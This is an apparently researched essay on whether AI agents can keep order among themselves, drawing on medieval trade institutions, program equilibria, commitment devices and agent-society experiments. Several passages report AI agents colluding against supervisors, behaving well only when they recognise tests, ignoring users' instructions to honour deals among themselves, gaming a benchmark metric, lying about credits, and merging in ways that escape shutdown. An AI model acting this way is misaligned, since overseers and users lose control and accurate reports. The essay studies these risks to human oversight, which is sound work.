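Gossip works less well among merchants who live far apart and rarely deal with the same person twice. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, consider an extreme case in which no two traders ever meet again and nobody sees anyone else's deals. Everyone then cheats, because traders can't tell who has cheated before. If they knew their partners' records, they could boycott cheats they had never dealt with.

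Medieval merchants had their own commercial code, the law merchant, and private judges who applied it. Milgrom and colleagues model a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to do anything:

1. Before a trade, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. If both have asked and both have clean records, they trade honestly. Otherwise, they do not trade.
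3. A trader whose partner cheats can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he asked about that partner first.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. The judge records any unpaid award, and future partners learn of it when they ask.

In one of their examples, an honest trade earns each side 1, while cheating an honest partner earns 7. Asking about a partner costs 1/3, making a complaint costs 3, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. A penalty of 6 leaves the cheat with 1, the same as an honest trader, and gives the victim 3, which just covers the complaint. The cheat will pay 6 if his future trade is worth at least that much to him. Each later trade earns him 2/3 after the cost of asking, and if he values each one at nine-tenths of the one before, together they are worth exactly 6. He would therefore refuse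 to pay more than 6, and a penalty below 6 would not deter him from cheating.

Like Salib and Goldstein's peace through trade, this works among AIs only while future trade is worth more to an AI than what it could steal. That may be enough to prevent cheating in sales of data or computing time, but it would not stop an AI that could seize its partners' data centres and never need to trade again.

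The judge might also threaten to report a false debt unless a trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can refuse if they expect one payment to lead to endless demands. In the example above, though, a trader asked for a tiny bribe would do better to pay it, cheat his next partner and never return. That would earn him almost 6.7, compared with 6 for refusing. Traders may therefore need to be more patient to keep the judge honest than to keep each other honest. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder still to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide real debts.

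Milgrom and colleagues took their inspiration partly from the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late 12th and early 13th centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed cheats they caught. Their model shows that a judge without force can work in principle, but the fairs are poor evidence that such a judge worked in practice.

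States later took over this kind of enforcement because, according to Milgrom and colleagues, a state that can seize a debtor's property spares every trader the expense of checking every partner. This suggests that rivals might adopt an enforcer even if they could manage without one. But AIs would save less this way if they could check records almost for free. In the example, free checks would raise the value of future trade from 6 to 9, which would also let the judge deter larger thefts.

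### Boycotts against a stronger ruler

Medieval merchants also had to protect themselves from the rulers of the cities they visited. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994) that merchant guilds arose because they let rulers credibly promise merchants safety.

Suppose the first 50 merchants in a city each bring its ruler 10 a year in taxes, and additional merchants add almost nothing because they compete for the same customers. If 100 merchants come and the ruler robs one of them of 20, that merchant may never return, but the other 99 bring in almost as much tax as before, so the ruler has reason to rob others too. If all 100 would leave after any robbery, robbing one would gain the ruler 20 but lose 500 a year in taxes.

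Such a boycott tends to unravel. Once the city is empty, the first merchant to return is worth 10 a year to the ruler. Robbing him would bring in 20 but lose the ruler more than that in future income, so the merchant can believe a promise of safety. Other merchants are tempted to return for the same reason. Greif and colleagues concluded that guilds had to punish members who broke a boycott. When the Hansa, a league of mostly German trading towns, stopped trading with Flanders in 1358, it threatened to expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. The Flemish came to terms in 1360.

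von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree about the punishment. They show that a guild able to limit its membership could sustain efficient trade without disciplining its members. In either version, traders restrain someone far stronger than any of them, but only because the ruler wants their business, and only if they can keep some people out.

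### Claims that a victim could sell

Medieval Iceland comes closer to a whole society without a shared enforcer. From about 930 it had a national assembly and courts, but no king, army or police. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* describes a political system in which people made, judged and enforced law privately, and notes its appeal to modern anarchists. Chieftains owned their offices and could sell them, and farmers could choose which chieftain to follow.

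An Icelander who killed or injured someone owed compensation to the victim or the victim's family. If he lost in court and did not pay, he became an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without owing anything. The winner had to enforce the verdict. The economist David Friedman, who favours replacing government with private firms, argued in 1979 that this did not leave the weak at the mercy of the strong, because a victim could transfer the claim to someone else.

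Suppose a poor farmer has a claim to 100 ounces of silver but only a one-in-ten chance of collecting it, so the claim is worth 10 ounces to him. A powerful neighbour with a nine-in-ten chance of winning could expect to make 60 ounces after spending 30 on the case. Both gain if the neighbour buys the claim for any price between 10 and 60 ounces. The offender then faces a strong opponent, so he gains less by picking on weak people.

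This protection depends on having several strong buyers. If one chieftain dominated a district, he could buy claims there for little more than 10, and nobody would buy a claim against him. By the early 13th century, about half a dozen families controlled most of the chieftaincies. They fought a long civil war, in which the Norwegian king recruited some of the leading chieftains as his followers. Between 1262 and 1264, the Icelanders agreed to pay him taxes and accept his rule.

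Friedman noted that the system lasted more than three centuries. He estimated that even during the civil war, the rate of killings was roughly the same as the murder rate in the United States in the 1970s. The order clearly didn't need an enforcer to function, but nothing in it stopped power from concentrating, much as power does in Papazyan's model of competing families. Because a foreign king intervened, nobody can tell whether the families would have produced a ruler of their own.

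### Could the keepers of order become rulers?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that private enforcers able to cooperate on law could also cooperate to rule. Nozick's rival protection agencies, for example, need an agreed way to settle their clients' quarrels, and few people would pay for an agency whose decisions the others ignored. Cooperating agencies can therefore ruin an outlaw agency by refusing to deal with it.

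The network could ruin an honest newcomer or a member that cut its prices in the same way. Cartels usually break down because outsiders enter the market or members secretly undercut one another, but here neither could win customers. The agencies could divide the country between them and start collecting taxes.

Friedman replied that an outlaw agency would lose its customers through ordinary competition, so the others wouldn't have to act together against it. He also expected the agencies to be too numerous to collude. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen answered that an outlaw agency might attract customers by promising never to hand them over for trial. He added that having many agencies might not prevent collusion, which depends on how many independent bodies can make a final decision. If there were enough agencies to prevent a cartel, their number might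 also keep them from punishing outlaws.

In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, Bryan Caplan (1993) distinguished boycotting a thief from boycotting an honest newcomer. People avoid a thief for their own safety, so nobody has to make them do it. An agency that boycotts an honest newcomer gives up a profitable deal mostly for its competitors' benefit, so it would rather leave the boycotting to them. In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, Caplan and Stringham (2003) developed this into the view that peaceful arbitration enforces itself while collusion does not.

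Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, think collusion takes only slightly more organisation than arbitration. An arbitration network already has to choose its members, arbitrators and rules, and needs a way to expel members who ignore a decision. It could use the threat of expulsion to stop members from arbitrating with newcomers, who would then have to fight over every dispute or give in. A member agency that made its own peace agreement with a newcomer would risk expulsion, and perhaps lose clients to tougher members. The network could also monitor the arbitrators, which is easier than detecting secret discounts by members.

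In their examples, organisations acquired this power while solving another problem. Guilds that formed to protect travelling merchants often went on to keep competitors out. American colleges created the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. In 1952 it adopted penalties for colleges that paid their players, and it became an effective cartel. But the guilds and the association operated under governments, so neither example shows that a cartel of armed agencies would become a government.

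Caplan's distinction still matters, but it depends on how well members can monitor one another. Suppose a forbidden deal with a newcomer would earn an agency 10, and expulsion from the network would cost it 100. The boycott holds if the network detects more than one such deal in ten. Human businesses can often hide enough of their deals to stay below that rate. If AIs kept a shared log of who had cheated, it might also expose anyone who dealt with an outcast. Easier monitoring would reduce the need for an enforcer, but it would also help the strongest members become one.

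Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably fail even without much coordination against them, and saw some reason for Caplan's optimism. But Hanson thought that even a small chance of severe collusion was enough to put most people off. As a compromise, Hanson proposed letting private firms make and enforce law, while a central power handled defence and stopped the firms from colluding. That central power would be a shared enforcer with a narrow job.

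### How size limits reputation

The economist Dani Rodrik has objected that self-enforcing agreements "do not scale up". A reply in Cato Unbound, *Polycentric Governance* (2007), points out that communities with their own customary law often bring in third parties rather than relying only on conscience or one-to-one retaliation. Third parties help, as the law merchant model shows, but news of cheating still has to reach the right people.

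Dixit modelled how a community's size affects honesty among traders who live around a circle. They meet near neighbours more often than distant strangers, though strangers offer larger gains, and news of cheating is less likely to reach people farther away. If the circle is small enough, everyone is honest. Past a critical size, honesty survives only between people who live fairly close together. As the circle grows further, that range shrinks, because traders meet each neighbour less often and so lose less if that neighbour stops trusting them. Dixit found that medium-sized communities can do worst, because reputation no longer works well in them but they are still too small to justify the cost of an outside enforcer.

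As a simpler example, suppose a trader could gain 4.5 by cheating, all his future trade is worth 9, and news of the cheating always reaches exactly 100 people. Among 100 traders, he would lose all 9, so he stays honest. Among 200, half of his future partners would know, so he would lose 4.5 and just break even. Among 1,000, he would lose only 0.9, so he would gain by cheating.

AIs might escape this limit, because an agent can message a million others almost as easily as one and can search a long record before each deal. If news of every theft reached everyone, the cheat would lose all 9 no matter how many traders there were. But false accusations could travel just as fast, and one owner could create thousands of accusers. Large groups of AIs would therefore still need some equivalent of the judge to check complaints, even if signed records of each deal settled most of them.

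### What AI agents would need

In most settings an AI agent can change its identity more easily than a medieval merchant could, because its owner can open another account or start another copy. Suppose the cheat in the law merchant example could buy a new identity for 2. He would abandon his name rather than pay the penalty of 6, and he would keep 5 of the 7 he took, compared with the 1 he would have earned from honest trade. The judge can deter him only if a new identity costs at least 6, which is six times the profit from an honest trade.

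A stable name is not enough either, because an owner can put a different model behind an old account. The account's past honesty would then be weak evidence of how it will behave. The opposite problem arises when many accounts run copies of the same model. If one of a thousand copies cheats, traders have to decide whether to boycott all of them. If they boycotted only the cheater, little would be lost by sacrificing any single copy's reputation.

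Registries and deposits, like those in AULA and *Governance by Design*, could deter cheats from starting again under new identities. But a registry that could shut any agent out of the economy would itself be close to a shared enforcer. Agents could instead limit newcomers to small deals until they had built up a record. A returning cheat would then miss out on the profit from larger deals for a while, but so would an honest newcomer.

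An agent also needs something to lose. One that exists for a single task may own nothing and expect no further trade, so only its owner's reputation or money can restrain it. Agents that last longer might be easier to restrain than people, because they can trade so often. An agent that made a deal every second and expected to run for another hour would have about 3,600 deals ahead of it. But if everyone knew exactly when it would shut down, its partners would have reason to distrust it in the final deal. A fully rational agent would then have no future trust to protect in the deal before that, and the distrust could spread back to the first deal.

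Anthropic's coding agents sometimes reached truces with no authority over them, but those groups had only three members. To test whether larger groups can also keep order this way, researchers could give agents conflicting goals and property worth keeping, then compare groups of ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand. Nobody in the trial should be able to punish an agent by force. If cheating stayed just as rare as the groups grew, and each agent put no more effort into checking its partners, size would not be the obstacle for agents that it was for people. Agents may behave well because they assume a human can shut them down, so researchers would also have to vary whether the agents expect anyone to step in.

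Trials could vary the price of a new identity to see whether agents stop being honest once starting again costs less than the penalty. They could also occasionally let agents steal more than all their future trade is worth, which would test the other limit on a judge without force. To test the dispute between Cowen and Caplan, the trials could add honest newcomers who offer members better terms. If members kept trading with the newcomers while boycotting cheats, that would support Caplan. If members shut the newcomers out and punished anyone who dealt with them, Cowen's cartel would have begun to form. The trials would also have to run long enough for wealth and power to build up, since Iceland's order looked stable for most of its history.

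## Whether AIs could bind one another in ways people cannot

Reputation stops restraining an AI once it can seize more than all its future trade is worth. A deal over most of the world's computing power would therefore need a stronger guarantee. AIs are software, so they might be able to give guarantees that people can't. They could read each other's code, redesign themselves so that others could check them, merge their goals, or build a new AI to enforce the deal. If any of these methods worked, AIs could bind themselves to such a deal, but humans might still be unable to use the same method.

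### What a guarantee is worth

Suppose two AIs contest resources worth 100. A war would destroy 30, and the stronger AI would have a 60% chance of winning the remaining 70. War is therefore worth 42 on average to the stronger AI and 28 to the weaker one. Both would do better than war under any split that gives the stronger AI between 42 and 72. If they share the 30 saved by peace equally, the stronger AI gets 57 and the weaker one gets 43.

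If the stronger AI is still growing, the commitment problem returns, and the weaker one may attack now to avoid worse terms later. A guarantee that held the stronger AI to 57 would prevent that war.

Humans who cannot fight, and whose support would not change either AI's chances, would get nothing from the bargain itself, even if the 100 includes land and machines that they own today. The AIs can divide all 100 without them. Sharing the saving three ways would give each AI 10 of it instead of 15, so neither has a reason to include humans. An AI that cared about humans could still provide for them out of its own share. Humans would also gain a place in the bargain if they could affect the war. If their help raised the weaker AI's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5, its share under the same rule would rise from 43 to 50, so it would be willing to give them as much as 7 in return.

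*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that guarantees also strengthen threats. The stronger AI could bind itself to fight unless it got 71, and the weaker AI would then do better to accept 29 than to fight a war from which it expects 28. But if the weaker AI had already bound itself to fight unless it got 57, the demands would add up to 128 and neither AI could back down. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI commitments could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations like this.

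### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. If both submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both get 2. If one player switched to any other program, the other's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 0. The players can therefore cooperate in a single game, without a court or the prospect of future trade.

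This program is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, it would defect against a copy with one irrelevant comment added to the code. A sturdier program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two such programs meet, the reasoning seems circular, since each program's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists, and both find it if they search far enough.

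*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines another approach, in which programs simulate each other. A program might cooperate 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy its move. The simulated opponent may start another simulation, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so their number would grow exponentially. A deal among many AIs would therefore need a more careful design.

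Even programs that can read all of each other's code may not cooperate, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes the outcomes of such games as counterintuitive and poorly understood. One open problem was what happens when a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, plays a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved that the suspicious program exploits the trusting one.

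AIs may see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that inspection adds nothing if each player can swap in a program that looks the same to its rival but makes a different move. They then gave eight simple programs partial information about their opponents. Programs that required 80% confidence before cooperating never reached full cooperation when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program they faced. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. For programs that required only 50% confidence, removing as little as 7% to 14% of the uncertainty was enough, while programs that required certainty needed complete information.

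These thresholds come from a tiny set of programs and would differ for real AIs. The sudden jump still matters for human overseers. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation to represent AIs colluding against the people who supervise them, and suggest that designers could limit how much agents learn about one another.

### What language models make of one another's strategies

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that programs in a 2013 tournament could read one another's code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models have made such reading more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated version of the game above and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's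 o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled the names in the code. Newer models probably do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is high for a deal that an AI can't reverse.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other over ten matches. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated game, both the honest and the deceptive types could take over and remain stable. In a more complex game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers displaced both. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match. After that, the agents relied mainly on what had happened in earlier matches, which is closer to reputation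 than to a binding commitment.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. One player could split 60 units equally or keep them all, and then the players swapped roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what each would do. Of the nine strategies, the one that scored highest shared only with players who would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

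Whether those unconditional sharers survived depended on how others treated anyone who exploited them. In simulated populations, they died out from about 80% of the starting mixes of strategies. They survived in the rest largely because of a strategy called Chivalry, which treated each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. This resembles Grace's idea of law as a promise to side with the victim. But Chivalry usually prevailed only if it was fairly common from the start. If 10% of the population began with a rival strategy that punished unconditional sharers, Chivalry needed a starting share of about 23% to prevail. Everyone in the game also took turns dividing the money, so even unconditional sharers had something to offer, whereas powerless humans might not.

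People could have read all the code and English that the models read in these experiments. The results therefore show that transparency can support cooperation, but not that AIs have a form of transparency that humans lack.

### Looking inside a neural network

The submitted programs fully determined each player's moves. An advanced AI's behaviour depends instead on a neural network with billions of numerical settings, called weights. Assadi argues that such networks are opaque even to themselves, and more like brains than formally verified software. Assadi isn't sure that sharing weights would give AIs any advantage over people, whose brains researchers can also scan.

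AIs could test one another in at least one way that people cannot. An AI that received a rival's weights could run thousands of copies of the rival in staged situations. But a rival that recognised the staging could behave well during the tests and break the deal later. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters cheating only if an agent cannot tell the tests from the real interaction. Handing over weights would also be risky, because the recipient could search them for weaknesses to attack.

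Researchers have made more progress on verifying which model is running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a check that replays a recorded request on the model an agent claims to use and compares the answers. Answers from two different models match on only about 6% of characters, and a substitute passes any one check at most 2% of the time and three independent checks at most eight times in a million. Cryptographic methods can prove that a model computed an answer faithfully without rerunning the model, though *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that some steps take 100 to 200 times as much work to verify as others. Both methods could stop an AI from switching to another model after an inspection, but neither shows what the approved model will do in a new situation. Humans could use both methods as well as AIs could.

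AIs might solve the problem by redesigning themselves to be easier to check, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They would first need to build minds that reliably did what the design specified. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure other countries about powerful AI, notes that current training methods sometimes fail to do this. Much more capable AIs might find a better method. But an AI would also have to prove that it had handed over all its resources to the new version and kept no hidden copy of the old one.

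### Merging goals

To merge, the AIs would have to check one new mind while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. In the example above, the merged successor would have to serve the stronger AI's goal well enough to be worth between 42 and 72 to that AI.

Dai's weighted average of goals doesn't automatically produce such a split. Suppose each AI values every unit of resources equally, and the successor gives 57% of the weight to the stronger AI's goal. Each unit then counts for more when spent on that goal, so the successor spends all 100 on it. The weaker AI gets nothing, which is worse for it than war. If each AI instead values resources logarithmically, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, the same weights produce a split of 57 and 43. AIs without diminishing returns could write the split into the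 successor's goal or draw lots with matching odds.

Merging could also reduce human control over AIs. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If mergers brought a large advantage, companies that kept their AIs under control would fall behind. An AI that humans could still overrule would also be a poor partner in other lasting deals, because its owners could make it break its commitments.

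### Building an enforcer together

AIs that wanted to keep their own goals could build an enforcer instead. Such a "treaty bot" could have a hidden flaw, and Assadi points out that less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect it.

Inspection would only have to reduce the risk that one party secretly controlled the enforcer, though, not eliminate it. If the stronger AI could use such control to take everything, the weaker AI would still prefer a promised 43 to war as long as the chance of this was below 35%. The stronger AI, promised 57, would accept a risk of up to 26% that its rival controlled the enforcer. A hidden flaw would also be less valuable if the enforcer, like Genoa's podestà, were too weak to defeat the parties together.

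Even a trustworthy enforcer would not remove the other obstacle Fearon identifies, which is that neither side can be sure how strong the other is. Suppose each AI thought it had an 80% chance of winning and so expected 56 from war. No split of 100 could give both more than half, so they could not agree unless they inspected each other closely enough to correct their estimates.

Human governments could use similar enforcers. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow a state's orders unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* imagines the United States and China agreeing to share future resources while neither knows which will dominate, with AIs helping to enforce the deal. Such agreements could include humans if governments made them while they still had bargaining power.

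An enforcer's first terms might last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. An enforcer that served only its builders might therefore leave humans out permanently. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better cooperation between agents could come at the expense of humans who are less able to use the technology.

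### Contracts that humans could check

Humans may not need to understand an AI to bind it to a contract. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose running an agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A small program can check the proof even if finding it took great skill, and it blocks the action if the proof fails.

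In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a three-night trip for at most 2,000 euros. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a separate payment of 300 euros. If the AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but lacks the required rating, it can't produce a valid proof, so the booking doesn't go through. Once the AI proves that the trip and visa are in place, the Airlock releases the payment without asking the family. They prove that the rules hold even if the agent is hostile, provided that the checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the agent's tools are sound.

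This answers part of the argument that humans could not join deals between AIs. People could rely on a simple checker to judge a superhuman mind's actions, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, as they probably are, that people could not judge its design. People would still have to know what to require, because a contract with a loophole would let through harmful actions that came with valid proofs.

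The method also requires that the Airlock be the agent's only way to affect whatever the contract protects. An AI with its own data centres and weapons could bypass the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues have developed the method for one agent under one contract. Rival AIs could extend it by placing their weapons behind shared gates, but humans would benefit only if they helped set the rules before losing control of the machines.

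### What would show that humans are shut out

An experiment could test whether AIs can bind each other using a method that humans can't use. Researchers would give two AIs conflicting goals and access to each other's weights, then let each decide whether to hand over something valuable. They would secretly train some of the AIs to break the deal in a rare situation that no inspector had seen. Human experts would get the same access, enough time, the best available tools and help from an AI they trusted.

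If the AIs identified the cheats far more reliably than the experts did, and kept their deals only when they could inspect each other, they would have a guarantee that humans couldn't check. Testing whether humans could join would also require the AIs to build an enforcer while one of them tried to hide a flaw in it. There would be strong evidence for exclusion of humans if the AIs usually found flaws that harmed AIs, but the experts and their tools missed flaws that harmed only the human participants.

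## What AI agents have done when left to govern themselves

Researchers have run smaller experiments in which language-model agents had to keep order among themselves. Some teams left the agents to resolve a conflict on their own, while others offered them a ready-made institution or put one agent in charge. In nearly all of these groups the agents started as equals, so the results are better evidence about whether an enforcer arises than about whether it would protect humans.

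### From robbery to a sovereign

The earliest of these experiments ended with every agent under one ruler. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine agents in a simulated world where food was scarce. (Gordon Dai, the lead author, is not the Dai who suggested that AIs might merge.) Each agent started with two units of food and ten of land. It could farm, trade, rob another agent or concede to one, and it remembered the last 30 actions it had been involved in. At first the agents robbed one another. Later they formed alliances, traded peacefully and expected protection from robbery, until one agent had absolute power over the rest.

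This matches Hobbes's account of how government begins, but the experiment's design contributed to the match. The prompt described a desire for peace and stability that grows out of the need to survive. Dai and colleagues also kept differences in strength small so that no agent could dominate too early, and they chose settings that kept the simulation moving towards order. The language model had probably also learned Hobbes's argument from its training data. The experiment shows that agents can act out a move from anarchy to a shared enforcer, but it is weak evidence that they would make that move without such prompting.

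### Truces and a contest

Newer models have settled conflicts without creating a ruler. Anthropic ran its experiment with three coding agents 120 times for each model, and nearly all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved after four hours, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two.

The more capable Mythos-class agents often won by force first, and in some runs the winner then gave up its advantage and joined a truce. Under theories of conquest, a winner has no reason to do that. The agents' training may explain it, and they also had little to lose by giving way, because none of them owned the software they were fighting over.

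In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare how well the software performed in each programming language and keep the best version. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Its version won, and the other two agents accepted the result.

The losers kept their word although nobody would have punished them for breaking it, so the agents governed themselves on a small scale. But the eventual winner had shaped the rules, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions to honour a deal the agents had made among themselves. More powerful agents could settle a dispute over human property this way, and the owners might lose their property through a procedure that every agent accepted.

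### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) set up five simulated towns, each run by ten agents for 15 days. In four of the towns, all the agents used the same model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models. Agents had to keep up their energy to stay alive, and the rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Any agent at the town hall could propose a new rule, or a payment or penalty for a particular agent, and a proposal passed if 70% of the votes were in favour. The agents could therefore have created a shared enforcer by vote, but offenders went unpunished unless the agents voted to act.

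| Town | Voting | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | None | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate, with real disagreement | Many, rising throughout | 10 | 12 |
| Mixed | The most votes, around 55% in favour | 237, mostly early | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals | Many, until all had died by day 4 | 0 | 0 |
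| GPT-5-mini | None | Few | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town avoided violence without an enforcer, but its agents lied to one another. They said they had run out of credits and asked for more when the records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, the most in any town. The Gemini town stayed violent for the full 15 days, yet all ten agents survived. This resembles Hirshleifer's lasting anarchy, in which fighting brings little advantage and everyone can still make a living.

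The two towns that died out reveal little about the dangers of living without an enforcer, because their agents neglected to look after themselves and had little to fight over. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) later rebuilt the town and studied the original logs. They report in *Guardrails Between Agents* that the agents appear to have died from lack of energy rather than from crime, and that some still had credits that would have bought more energy. Crime also gained the offender nothing of value.

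In the mixed town, agents' conduct seemed to depend on their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4% when they lived with other models. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes there. An order among different AIs might therefore be better or worse than any one model's record suggests. But the mixed town had only two or three agents of each kind. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they give figures for only one run of each.

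The agents also struggled to complete deals. In the Grok town, they made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. The records from all five towns contain only two confirmed trades for votes, one of which the recipient later refunded, and no confirmed completed bribes. The towns had no way to make either side keep such a promise, and an enforcer would provide one.

### When a working institution is on offer

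Agents cooperate much more when someone gives them a reliable way to bind themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. The newer models nearly always defected in the plain games. The researchers then added repeated play, records of past behaviour, mediators and contracts.

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Otherwise the two choices earn the same, so a selfish player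 never does worse by delegating.

A contract moves points between the players instead. If a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 rather than 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice. Each agent proposed its own mediator or contract, the group voted, and the agents then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

| Added to the game | Share of the possible gains from cooperation |
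|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Partners' records, including whom they had dealt with | 23% |
| Partners' own records only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediators | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the higher-scoring models became more common. These populations reached at least 99% of the possible gains with repeated play, mediators or contracts, but fell to 2% without any of them. Selfish competition can therefore strengthen cooperation as long as the institution rewards cooperation.

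Reputation, which the Maghribi traders relied on, did much worse. The agents punished partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. If agents kept doing this, a good reputation would bring them little benefit, so it would do little to keep them honest.

These results show that agents can recognise a good enforcer and agree on one. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The games did not test whether agents could build an enforcer, because the rules guaranteed that the mediator would play as promised and that every contract would pay out. No agent could attack the mediator, bribe it or take back a decision after delegating.

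Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, found a similar advantage for guarantees in a market with 18 agents. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. Swapping one unit for another therefore left each side 2 better off, while an agent that received a unit and sent nothing gained 3. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary of the results, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly penalties or a court that checked complaints against a public record.

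Agents may be reluctant to join an institution that punishes its members. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied games in which each player can contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Models that reason at length before answering often avoided the institution that could impose penalties, and they left the contributing to others. Some models without such reasoning joined that institution and contributed.

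The difference may arise because delegating to a mediator in CoopEval was free, whereas members in games of this kind usually have to give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Each would rather leave the punishing to someone else, just as four armed rivals might each wait for another to fund their enforcer. Better reasoning could make agents quicker to accept an enforcer that needs no contributions from them, but slower to contribute to one that does.

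### Leaders whose followers can leave

An agent with authority may use it against the agents it leads. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models a population in which agents can run their own affairs or join a group under a leader. Every group has a fixed running cost, which its members share equally, so each member pays less in a larger group. But members lose something by giving up control, and the leader can exploit them, since they can leave only at set times.

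Let *K* be the group's running cost per round and *s* what each follower loses by giving up control. Joining a group of *m* agents, including the leader, is worthwhile if

*m* ≥ *K* / (*K* − *s*).

In the experiments, *K* was 1 and *s* was 0.6. A follower in a group of two would pay 0.5 and lose 0.6, for a total of 1.1, which is more than the 1 it would pay alone. In a group of three, the total drops to about 0.93, so three is the smallest group worth joining.

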